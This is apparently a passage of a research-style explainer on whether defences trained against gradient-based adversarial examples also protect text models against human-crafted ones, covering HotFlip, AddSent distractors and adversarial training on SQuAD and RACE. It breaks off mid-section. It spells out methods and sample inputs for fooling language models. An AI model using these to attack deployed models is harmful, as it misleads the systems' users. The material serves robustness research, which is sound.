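# Whether defences against gradient-based adversarial examples carry over to human-crafted ones

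## Two kinds of adversarial example, and how to tell whether a defence carries over

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as a modified test input that "induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. NIST traces the idea to 1988, and to work in 2004 on getting spam past simple filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found such inputs by computing how a model's output responds to small changes. In image classification, the changes could be too small for a person to notice.

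Inputs found that way are gradient-based adversarial examples. A human-crafted adversarial example is an input that people design, write or correct so that a model gets it wrong while a human reader still gets it right. People make these using what they know about language and the model, without any calculus. Real attackers often work like this. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

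Many defences train a model against gradient-based examples, which a computer can produce during training. Such a defence *carries over* if it also reduces errors on a kind of attack it wasn't designed for.

### Following the gradient

A model's loss measures how wrong its output is, given the correct answer. The gradient of the loss tells us how fast the loss changes when each number that goes into the calculation increases slightly. Ordinary training computes the gradient for the model's internal parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient for the input to change the input in ways that raise the loss.

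The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the parameters and $L$ the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. One of the networks attacked this way misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps like this and pulls the input back whenever it goes outside the permitted bound.

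The standard defence is adversarial training, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective behind it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. In the inner maximisation, the attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ in that set that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, the trainer perturbs each training batch using projected gradient descent, then updates the model on the perturbed batch. With this method, Mądry and colleagues kept accuracy above 89% on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, and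 at 46% on the harder CIFAR10 images.

The objective guarantees robustness only to perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. If the inner maximum is small for some input, then no perturbation in the set can fool the model there. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured, with experiments in support, that a model trained against projected gradient descent would resist any other gradient-based attack within the same set. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), the cruder practice of adding adversarial examples to the training data also gives no robustness guarantee against new kinds of attack. A sentence that a person writes from scratch lies outside any small region around an existing input, so only an experiment can show whether the defence helps there.

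### Why text is awkward

The method above needs inputs that can change by small amounts, as when a pixel gets one per cent brighter. Language models take in discrete symbols, so a word such as "good" can't be changed by one per cent. Researchers have found two ways round this.

One is to attack a layer further in. A text model first turns each word into a word vector, or embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and those numbers can shift smoothly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, strung the vectors of a text together into one long vector $s$ and moved it by

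$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \theta),$$

a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct label (and so most raises the loss). Training on the shifted vectors is embedding-space adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues had to rescale the vectors to a fixed size first, since otherwise the model could have made any shift trivial by learning enormous vectors.

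They also tried virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no correct labels and so can use unlabelled text. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's predicted probabilities, and penalises the model for that change. On film reviews, it cut the ordinary test error from 7.39% to 5.91%.

Miyato and colleagues proposed embedding-space training only to smooth the classifier so that it does better on ordinary text, not as a security measure. A shifted vector usually corresponds to no word, so an attacker who can only type cannot supply one. Anyone who uses the method to defend against text that people write is therefore relying on robustness to shifted vectors carrying over to that text.

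The other way round the problem is to keep real text and use the gradient only to choose the edit. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, did this for a news classifier that reads one character at a time. The model represents each character as a row of zeros with a single one marking which letter it is. Changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ takes the one away from position $a$ and puts it at position $b$, so the gradient gives an estimate of the effect on the loss:

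$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to score every possible swap at every position, whereas trial and error would need a separate run for each. A search over promising combinations then finds several swaps that work well together. Changing a single letter can be enough. When "mood" became "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary, the model's label changed from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. Such edits had little effect on human readers. The median accuracy of crowdworkers who sorted the same stories fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

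Adversarial examples were much harder to make by swapping whole words. Swapping "good" for "bad" in a film review changes the right answer, so the model should change its prediction. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only close synonyms of the same part of speech, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had got right.

### What "human-crafted" covers

The label covers three rather different procedures, and a result on one of them need not hold for the others.

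People can design a rule and let software apply it. In AddSent, a test set from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, a program adds to a passage a distracting sentence that resembles the question, and crowdworkers correct the grammar. AddSent uses whichever approved sentence lowers the model's score most, while a variant called AddOneSent picks one at random. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" the rule produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." A person reading the passage can easily ignore this sentence.

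People can also write examples freely against a live model, watching its predictions and rewording until it fails. The best-known collection is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of inference problems that people wrote in three rounds to fool successive models. To fool a sentiment classifier, someone might write, "I expected to hate every minute, and the film let me down." The phrases "hate" and "let me down" suggest a bad review, but the writer liked the film.

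Finally, people can swap words in an existing text without adding or deleting any. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave 43 crowdworkers film reviews and a classifier with 93.8% accuracy. After each change, the workers saw the model's new confidence, and the interface highlighted the words that mattered most to the prediction. For example, a worker might replace "boring" with "dreary" in "a dreadful, boring movie" and see whether the confidence drops.

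In a warm-up task where workers could write whatever they liked, they fooled the model 80% of the time. When the same workers had to swap single words and preserve the meaning, the figure fell to 48.8%. Other people then rated the altered reviews, and only 58% of the successful ones still carried their original sentiment, so roughly 28% of the reviews yielded an example that fooled the model and kept its meaning. The sentiment of the other successful ones had shifted for human readers too, so they should not count against a defence.

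### Automatic word swaps are a third thing

Much of the evidence on text defences concerns attacks that a program generates without using gradients. Many of these are word-substitution attacks, which swap words for near-synonyms until the model makes a mistake. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) divides word-level attacks into those that follow gradients, those that find and replace the most influential words, and those that simply try similar words. TextFooler and the Genetic attack both work without gradients. TextFooler, one of the most widely used attacks, ranks words by their importance to the prediction and works down the list, querying the model as it goes. The Genetic attack evolves a population of altered texts.

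If a model trained on shifted word vectors holds up well against TextFooler, the defence has carried over to an attack it wasn't built for. But TextFooler generates its adversarial examples automatically, so the result is only indirect evidence about human-crafted ones.

How indirect the evidence is depends on the kind of human-crafted example. Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between human and automatic word swaps in most comparisons, and TextFooler kept the original sentiment in 93% of its successful attacks, much better than the crowdworkers did. Evidence from word-substitution attacks is probably a fair guide to swaps that people would choose, but it is a poor guide to distractor sentences or free writing, where the text can change in ways that no list of synonyms allows.

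### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang distinguished two weaknesses, and most later arguments use this distinction. *Oversensitivity* is changing the answer when the input changes in a way that should not matter, as when "mooP" makes a classifier label world news as science. *Overstability* is keeping an answer, or matching on surface words, when the input differs in a way that should matter. They illustrate it with "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The sentences look alike but state different facts, and an overstable model treats them as interchangeable.

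AddSent can be confusing as an example of overstability, because adding the distractor does change the model's answer. The overstability is in how the model compares sentences. It doesn't distinguish NBC from ABC or foreign from domestic, so it treats the distractor as if it answered the question.

Adversarial training within a bound rewards a model for keeping the right answer when its input changes slightly, which directly addresses oversensitivity. The objective does not reward the model for detecting that one changed name makes a sentence irrelevant, although a smoother model might conceivably do better at that too.

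### Carrying over is not attack transferability

Attack transferability is the tendency of an example that fools one model to fool another. NIST describes how attackers exploit this by training their own substitute model, computing gradients on it, and sending the resulting examples to a target whose internals they cannot see. Whether a defence carries over is a separate question about how the same defended model handles different kinds of attack.

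Adversarial examples can transfer only partly from one model to another. In one experiment, Jia and Liang searched for ten-word strings, mostly gibberish, that would make a particular reading-comprehension model fail. Adding the strings to passages lowered the targeted model's F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers from 0 to 100, from 80.0 to 2.7. The same strings in the same passages lowered the score of a model with a different design only from 75.4 to 51.1.

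Most human-crafted test sets are fixed collections of examples written to fool an earlier model. A newer model with a defence may score well on such a set simply because the examples never transferred to it. Training the same model with and without the defence, then comparing the two on the same set, guards against this confusion.

### Three yardsticks

Even with that comparison in hand, "it helped" can mean several things. Call the score on the ordinary, unattacked test set the clean score. Three measures are in play:

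- The raw gain is the rise in the score on the adversarial set.
- The gap to clean is the clean score minus the adversarial score, and one looks at whether it shrinks.
- Error reduction is the share of the remaining error that the defence removes, or the gain divided by (100 minus the old score). One compares the figure for the adversarial set with the figure for the clean set.

They can disagree. Take a made-up defence that improves both scores:

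| | Without defence | With defence | Gain | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 90 | 92 | 2 | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| Adversarial score | 60 | 64 | 4 | 4 of 40, or 10% |
| Gap to clean | 30 | 28 | | |

The defence improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by 4 points and narrowed the gap between ordinary and adversarial inputs, so by both measures it carries over. However, it removed a fifth of the errors on ordinary inputs and only a tenth of those on adversarial ones, which looks more like a general improvement to the model than a specific defence against the attack.

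The disagreement arises because the clean and adversarial errors start at different levels. If the clean error is $e_c$ and the adversarial error $e_a$, and the defence removes shares $r_c$ and $r_a$ of them, the gap shrinks whenever $r_a e_a > r_c e_c$. With errors of 10 and 40, the gap shrinks if the share removed from the adversarial error is more than a quarter of the share removed from the clean error. In the table, removing anything above 5% of the adversarial error would have narrowed the gap. The gap can also narrow because clean accuracy falls, and NIST notes that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data. If the clean score drops from 90 to 86 while the adversarial score stays at 60, the gap falls by 4 points without any improvement on the adversarial set.

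Error reduction has a weakness too, because it treats a score of 100 as attainable. The people Jia and Liang tested scored 92.6 F1 on the original questions and 89.2 on AddOneSent, so some of the remaining error is beyond human readers as well. The raw gain matters most to someone deciding whether to use a defence at all. But comparing error reductions is a more demanding test, and probably a fairer one, of the claim that a defence protects against human-crafted attacks in particular.

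In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained their news classifier in several ways and attacked it again. Embedding-space training in the style of Miyato and colleagues reduced the clean error from 8.27% to 8.03%, a relative drop of about 3%, and the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 87.43%, a relative drop of about 11%. Training on HotFlip's own letter swaps gave relative drops of about 7% in clean error and 29% in the attack's success rate. If one treats the success rate as an error rate, embedding-space training did carry over from shifted vectors to real typed characters, on all three yardsticks. But the attack still succeeded almost nine times in ten, and it used a gradient to choose every edit.

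## Hand-designed distractors in reading comprehension, 2017 to 2018

Jia and Liang tested their distractor sentences on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, the model has to pick out the stretch of words in the paragraph that answers it. In 2017 the task looked nearly solved, with the best system at 84.7 F1 and people at 91.2. The attack changed that impression and led to much later work. For *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in language-inference models, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) started from this study and two others and followed the citations to 69 papers.

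An attack on a passage must not change the correct answer. With images this is easy, because a change too small to see can't alter what the picture shows. The nearest equivalent in text is a paraphrase, but automatic paraphrasing often changes the meaning by accident. Jia and Liang instead added a sentence $s$ to the passage $p$ and kept the question $q$ and the answer $a$ the same, so that $(p, q, a)$ becomes $(p + s, q, a)$. The answer stays correct as long as $s$ doesn't contradict it. They put $s$ at the end of the passage because readers expect a topic sentence at the start, and a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

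### How AddSent makes a distractor

Take the question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. AddSent works in four steps.

1. *Alter the question.* The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a standard set of word vectors. "Domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC". If no word changes, the program leaves the passage as it was.
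2. *Invent an answer.* Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one fake answer for each by hand. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software doesn't recognise as a named person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. *Make a statement.* About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn questions into statements. One of them turns "what/which X does Y?" into "The X of [answer] does Y", which gives an NBC division of Central Park that handles foreign television distribution.
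4. *Correct it.* Five crowdworkers edit each sentence independently. Three others then throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

AddSent needs only a handful of queries to find the surviving sentence that hurts a model most. AddOneSent picks a surviving sentence at random, so it needs no queries and gives every model the same examples.

The crowdworkers seem to have proofread well. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases in which a strong model had failed and found only one distractor that arguably answered the question. In that one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

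AddAny, the search behind the gibberish strings mentioned earlier, drops grammar altogether. It starts from ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. For each position it tries 20 random common words plus every word in the question, and keeps whichever word minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat a \sim f(p+s,\,q)}\big[\mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a)\big],$$

the F1 score to be expected if one drew an answer $\hat a$ from the model's own probabilities. The search makes up to six passes over the ten words, and adds four fresh random starts if three passes haven't worked. It uses the probabilities because the score of the model's single best answer only changes in jumps, which gives the search little to follow. AddCommon is the same search without the question's words. Neither uses a gradient, and neither involves a person once the search begins, so both belong with automatic attacks such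 as TextFooler.

### Scores in 2017

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two neural readers, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble of several. They measured F1 on 1,000 questions:

| | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
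| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve other published models that had not been used to design it. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Under AddOneSent, the average works out to 46.6. The highest score under AddSent was also 46.6, from the single-model version of Mnemonic Reader, which had scored 78.5 on the clean questions. Jia and Liang guessed that a layer linking distant parts of the passage helped it gather more evidence for the true answer.

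People scored 79.5 on AddSent, 13 points below their clean score, but much of that drop comes from the scoring rule. AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of each question, and if five groups of people answer the same question, one group will quite often make a mistake unrelated to the distractor. People picked their answer from the distractor in 27.3% of their errors, compared with 96.6% for models. The 3-point drop on AddOneSent is a better measure of how much the distractors confused people.

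In a typical failure, a passage stated that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The BiDAF ensemble correctly answered Elway when asked for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. After the attack added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered Jeff Dean.

The pattern of successes also suggests that the models were matching words. Among questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right under attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and if the question is short, that may leave few words in common between it and the distractor.

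Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found more direct evidence. They estimated how much each question word contributed to a model's answer by summing the gradient of the answer's probability along a path from an empty question to the real one. Jia and Liang's attacks were 50% more likely to succeed when the distractor contained the nouns that had contributed most. So the gradient helps predict which hand-designed distractors will work, even though nobody used it to write them.

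These scores come from models that have long since been replaced. Later models cope much better with distractors, but the weakness did not disappear. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 on a harder task that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding four fake paragraphs with a plausible alternative chain of facts lowered its F1 from 91.1 to 77.0 on a sample of 250 questions.

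### Which examples fooled other models

AddSent examples transferred well between models. Sentences chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM brought the BiDAF ensemble down to 39.1, not far above the 34.2 it scored on sentences chosen against itself. Random sentences from AddOneSent left it at 46.9, so choosing sentences to fool one model produced examples harder for another. AddAny strings transferred far less well, and those built against the single Match-LSTM left the BiDAF ensemble at 60.9.

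One explanation is that AddSent exploits a tendency that all these models shared, whereas AddAny also exploits quirks of a particular network. But nonsense strings can transfer between models too. Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted AddAny to multiple-choice questions about film plots and let the search use words from the wrong options. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 13.6% for their convolutional models and from 81.1% to 23.2% for their recurrent ones; guessing would give 20%. Strings built against either type lowered the other's accuracy to about 22%. This result is compatible with Jia and Liang's, because the two types differed only in how they combined information, and words from a wrong option probably mislead any model that matches words.

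Because AddSent sentences transfer between models, a fixed set of them is still a reasonable test for a model they did not target, and a better one than a fixed set of AddAny strings.

### Retraining on the attack

Jia and Liang tested the obvious defence, which is to train on distractors. They used the raw output of the first three steps, one sentence per training example, because crowdsourcing corrections for the whole training set would have cost too much. They trained one copy of the single BiDAF model from scratch on these examples together with the originals, and a second copy on the originals alone.

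Retraining raised F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, while the clean score slipped from 75.8 to 75.1. Jia and Liang then made a variant, AddSentMod, which put the distractor at the beginning of the passage and took the fake answers from a different list, with "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean" for people. On this variant the retrained model scored 39.2 and the ordinary model 34.3. Retraining had removed 55% of the remaining error on AddSent but only 7% on AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the stock fake answers.

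So a defence can fail to carry over even between two versions of one human-designed attack. A person who recognised the Jeff Dean sentence as irrelevant would have no more trouble with a Charles Babbage sentence at the start of the passage. This is discouraging for defences trained on shifted word vectors, because those vectors differ much more from a distractor sentence than AddSent differs from AddSentMod. However, shifted vectors have no stock names or fixed position, so a model trained on them can't learn these particular shortcuts.

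### Varying the distractor

AddSentMod changed the position and the names together, so the experiment couldn't show which mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two and tried to remove both shortcuts. Their AddSentDiverse puts each training distractor at a random place in the passage. It draws the fake answer at random from all SQuAD training answers of the right type, rather than using one stock name per type. For example, a fake city could be any city that was the answer to another question.

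They used a stronger reader than Jia and Liang had, a BiDAF with an extra attention layer and better word representations, and made distractor examples 20% of its training data. They also added two test sets. AddSentPrepend moves the distractor to the front and changes nothing else, and AddSentRandom puts it anywhere. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | Clean | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
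|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The second row closely reproduces the earlier failure. Training on AddSent raised the score on AddSentMod by 4.9 points, the same gain as in Jia and Liang's experiment with a weaker model. Moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 28 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5, so position accounted for most of the drop. After training on AddSentDiverse, the model's four scores under attack were within 1.5 points of each other.

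Wang and Bansal had a simple account of the position shortcut. Let $X$ be the distractor's position in the training passages counted from the front, and $Y$ its position counted from the back. A model that learns both distributions can rate how likely sentence $a$ of $n$ is to be the distractor by

$$P(X = a) + P(Y = n - a),$$

without reading a word of it. If the distractor always comes last, this rating singles out the last sentence. Random placement makes it nearly flat, which leaves the model nothing to gain from position. To test the idea, they trained one model with distractors always in third place and another with distractors always in sixth. Typical SQuAD passages have three to seven sentences, so the sixth is usually close to the end. The formula predicts that both models should do better with distractors at the end than at the front, and that the difference should be much larger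 for the second. The first scored 75.5 and 72.8, the second 77.7 and 64.4.

The list of names mattered less. Going back to the fixed fake answers while keeping random placement lowered the score on AddSentMod from 77.1 to 73.7.

This is a large improvement, but it's doubtful that it counts as carrying over. Wang and Bansal knew how AddSentMod worked and trained on distractors that varied in the same two ways. In terms of the adversarial training objective, they enlarged the set of attacks used in training to include the test attack. Every distractor in training and testing was still an altered copy of the question with a false answer in it.

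A later experiment suggests that a model can exploit that regularity as well. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, built a version of AddSent for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading exams. Their distractors already varied as Wang and Bansal recommended, appearing at random positions and using false answers taken from each question's own wrong options. Training on them raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a much stronger language model, from 62.3% to 88.0% under the attack. The trained model scored only 82.1% on ordinary passages, even though adding a misleading sentence should not make the questions easier.

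Si and colleagues then inserted the unaltered question followed by the *correct* answer, which should make the task trivial. The ordinary model scored 95.8%, but the model trained on distractors scored 19.7%, worse than guessing among four options. It had apparently learned to treat any answer next to question-like text as wrong. This is overstability again, because the model was not checking whether the sentence matched the question.

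The same experiments tested whether training against one kind of attack helped against others. Training on distractor sentences slightly lowered RoBERTa's scores on misspelled words and on two attacks that replace the wrong options. One of those two attacks takes its new wrong options from phrases in the passage, and training on it raised accuracy against distractor sentences from 62.3% to 76.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that it made the model rely less on matching text. A cruder rule, rejecting any option that appears word for word in the passage, would explain the gain equally well, because in both attacks a wrong option appears there and in RACE the right answer normally doesn't.

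*Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) varied the training examples further. They include passages with several distractors at random positions, distractors that repeat the true answer, and passages with the answer sentence removed, which makes the question unanswerable. A simple rule such as "reject the odd sentence" works less well on this mixture, but someone still has to think of each shortcut before adding examples to counter it.

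### Changing the reader

Randomising the positions and names in distractors doesn't teach a model that "foreign" is the opposite of "domestic". Word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms appear in similar contexts. Wang and Bansal therefore gave each word in the question and the passage two extra input features, which record whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of it, according to WordNet.

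With these features and AddSentDiverse, the model scored 78.91 on AddSent, and its clean score recovered almost fully, to 84.49. Wang and Bansal write that the features improve robustness only when combined with adversarial training, because ordinary SQuAD has too few misleading sentences to teach the model to use the features. Their scores support this less clearly than Wang and Bansal suggest, since the features added 2.2 points on AddSent with ordinary training and 2.0 with adversarial training. The claim holds up better when judged by error reduction, because those gains remove about 4% and 9% of the remaining error, respectively.

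About two-thirds of the final model's mistakes on AddSent were on questions that it also got wrong without a distractor. In another third, it still chose an answer from the distractor. This happened mainly when the attack had swapped names, such as NBC and ABC, which a list of antonyms doesn't help distinguish, or had produced a faulty sentence that did answer the question.

*Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) put a sentence selector in front of the reader and did not train the reader on distractors. The reader received only the sentence judged most likely to contain the answer. This raised F1 on AddSent from 52.6 to 59.7 for one reader, but only from 57.7 to 58.5 for another. When the experimenters supplied the correct sentence, the two readers scored 84.2 and 82.5. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in choosing the sentence, which the selector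 could also get wrong.

Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, attributed the models' errors to a lack of information about how words relate. A person who knows that Brooklyn is a borough can answer a question about a "borough" from a passage saying that the garment industry is reviving in Brooklyn. Wang and Jiang's Knowledge Aided Reader, or KAR, takes such links from WordNet, which groups words into sets of synonyms and connects the sets by relations such as "part of" and "kind of". A chain of relations can join distant words. Keratin is a substance in feathers, a feather is part of a bird, and a parrot is a kind of bird, so three steps lead from "keratin" to "parrot".

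Let $S_w$ be the synonym sets that contain the word $w$, and $S^*_w(\kappa)$ all the sets within $\kappa$ steps of those. KAR treats $w_1$ as connected to $w_2$ when

$$S^*_{w_1}(\kappa) \cap S_{w_2} \neq \emptyset.$$

With $\kappa = 0$, only synonyms count. Wang and Jiang chose three steps, which gave each word an average of 2.2 connections and produced the best clean score. Longer chains added too many irrelevant links.

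KAR uses the connections in its two attention steps, which mix information from some words into the representations of others. The first step compares the words of the passage with those of the question. Before comparing them, KAR adds to each word's representation a weighted summary of the passage words connected to it, so the representation of "borough" already includes information from "Brooklyn". The second step relates the passage words to one another. Other models let each word draw on the entire passage, but KAR lets it draw only on the words connected to it. In this step, a distractor can therefore affect the rest of the passage only where WordNet links their words.

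KAR scored 60.1 on AddSent and 72.3 on AddOneSent, with a clean score of 84.9. The five leading models that Wang and Jiang compared it with scored between 45.2 and 58.5 on AddSent. KAR's AddSent score is well below the 78.9 that Wang and Bansal reached, but they trained their model on near copies of the test sentences. KAR saw no such sentences in training, so it cannot have memorised where distractors go or which names they use.

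When Wang and Jiang replaced KAR's two knowledge-based steps with standard ones, F1 fell by 7.8 points on AddSent, 9.1 on AddOneSent and 4.2 on clean questions. The knowledge therefore added more points under attack than on clean questions, which narrowed the gap between them. As a share of the error left by the standard steps, though, the reduction was about 16% on AddSent, 25% on AddOneSent and 22% on clean questions. By that stricter measure, WordNet improved KAR's reading comprehension in general, with little sign of special protection against distractors.

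## Training on perturbed word vectors, and the negative result of 2019

The defences of 2018 either trained a reading-comprehension model on distractors or gave it extra knowledge of how words relate. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) instead shifted the model's word vectors along the gradient during training, as Miyato and colleagues had done with film reviews. The model's scores rose slightly on both AddSent and AddOneSent, but Yang and colleagues concluded that the training did little against distractors. They described how to bridge the gap between gradient-based examples and ones made with human knowledge as an open question.

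### What the shifts do to a model

Miyato and colleagues also trained their film-review classifier with random shifts of the word vectors, which helped much less than gradient-based shifts. Test error fell from 7.39% to 7.20% with random shifts and to 6.21% with gradient-based ones. When the training also used unlabelled reviews, test error was 6.78% with random shifts and 5.91% with virtual adversarial training. The vectors of a whole review together have many thousands of dimensions, and in such a space a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. A small step in that direction barely changes the loss, so the model learns little from it.

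Adversarial training also rearranged the word vectors. "Good" was the fourth-nearest word to "bad" after ordinary training, but only the 36th after adversarial training. If the two vectors are close together, a small shift can turn a good review into a bad one, so the loss pushes them apart.

This is some reason to hope the method would help with distractors, since the reading-comprehension models of 2018 had trouble distinguishing "foreign" from "domestic". But the label of a film review depends directly on words like "good" and "bad", whereas few ordinary SQuAD questions depend on the difference between "foreign" and "domestic", so training on them puts much less pressure on a model to separate the two words.

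The method may also make a model less sensitive to its input in general. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts $y$ as $\theta x$. Suppose that we penalise the model for its errors and also for any change in its prediction when $x$ moves by a fixed $\delta$, as virtual adversarial training does:

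$$\sum_i \Big[(\theta x_i - y_i)^2 + \big(\theta(x_i+\delta) - \theta x_i\big)^2\Big]$$

The best parameter is then

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2 + \delta^2)}.$$

The $\delta^2$ comes from the penalty, which shrinks $\theta$ and so makes the prediction depend less on $x$. In a large network, a similar effect can keep the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, which would explain better scores on ordinary text. Altinisik and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers against automatic attacks and found that shifting word vectors improved performance on ordinary text, while training on altered text gave better robustness.

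### The training method

Yang and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text and that others could train further for a particular task. BERT comes in two sizes, base and large. Let $x$ be the vectors of all the words in the question and passage, $y$ the correct answer, and $\hat\theta$ the current parameters, which stay fixed while the shift is worked out. The shifted input is

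$$x_{\text{AT}} = x + \epsilon\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y; \hat\theta).$$

Miyato and colleagues had used a step of fixed length $\epsilon$. Yang and colleagues instead made $\epsilon$ a fraction of the input vector's length, 0.01 for SQuAD and 0.001 for the RACE exams. At 0.01, a shift spread evenly over the input moves each word's vector by about 1%, but the gradient can also concentrate the shift on a few words. In a SQuAD input of the maximum size, 416 word vectors, a shift concentrated on one word would move its vector by about 20% if all the vectors had equal length.

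Yang and colleagues left out the vector rescaling that Miyato and colleagues had needed, because BERT already does something similar in its first layer.

For each batch, they minimised the sum of the ordinary and the adversarial loss:

$$L(x, y; \theta) + L(x_{\text{AT}}, y; \theta)$$

This is a cheaper procedure than the one Mądry and colleagues used for images, with one gradient step per example in place of many.

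The virtual variant chooses its shift using the model's predicted probabilities $p$:

$$r_{\text{VAT}} = \arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x; \hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x + r; \hat\theta)\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. At $r = 0$ the two distributions are identical and the gradient of their divergence is zero, so it gives no direction. The calculation therefore takes the gradient at a tiny random shift instead. Training then adds the divergence at $r_{\text{VAT}}$ to the loss.

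The variant needs no answers, so it can use unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had added 53,775 of these to SQuAD in *Know What You Don't Know*, creating SQuAD 2.0; the original set is now called SQuAD 1.1. Crowdworkers wrote the questions so that the paragraph seemed to contain an answer but did not. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" might wrongly give the name of the Act.

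Yang and colleagues added the unanswerable questions from the SQuAD 2.0 training set to the training of a SQuAD 1.1 model, which could not abstain. The training did not identify these questions as unanswerable. The loss only penalised the model for changing its prediction when the word vectors shifted.

### Better scores on ordinary questions

Adversarial training improved the results on all three reading tasks. The SQuAD figures are F1 on the development questions, since the official test questions are secret, and the RACE figures are accuracy on the test set:

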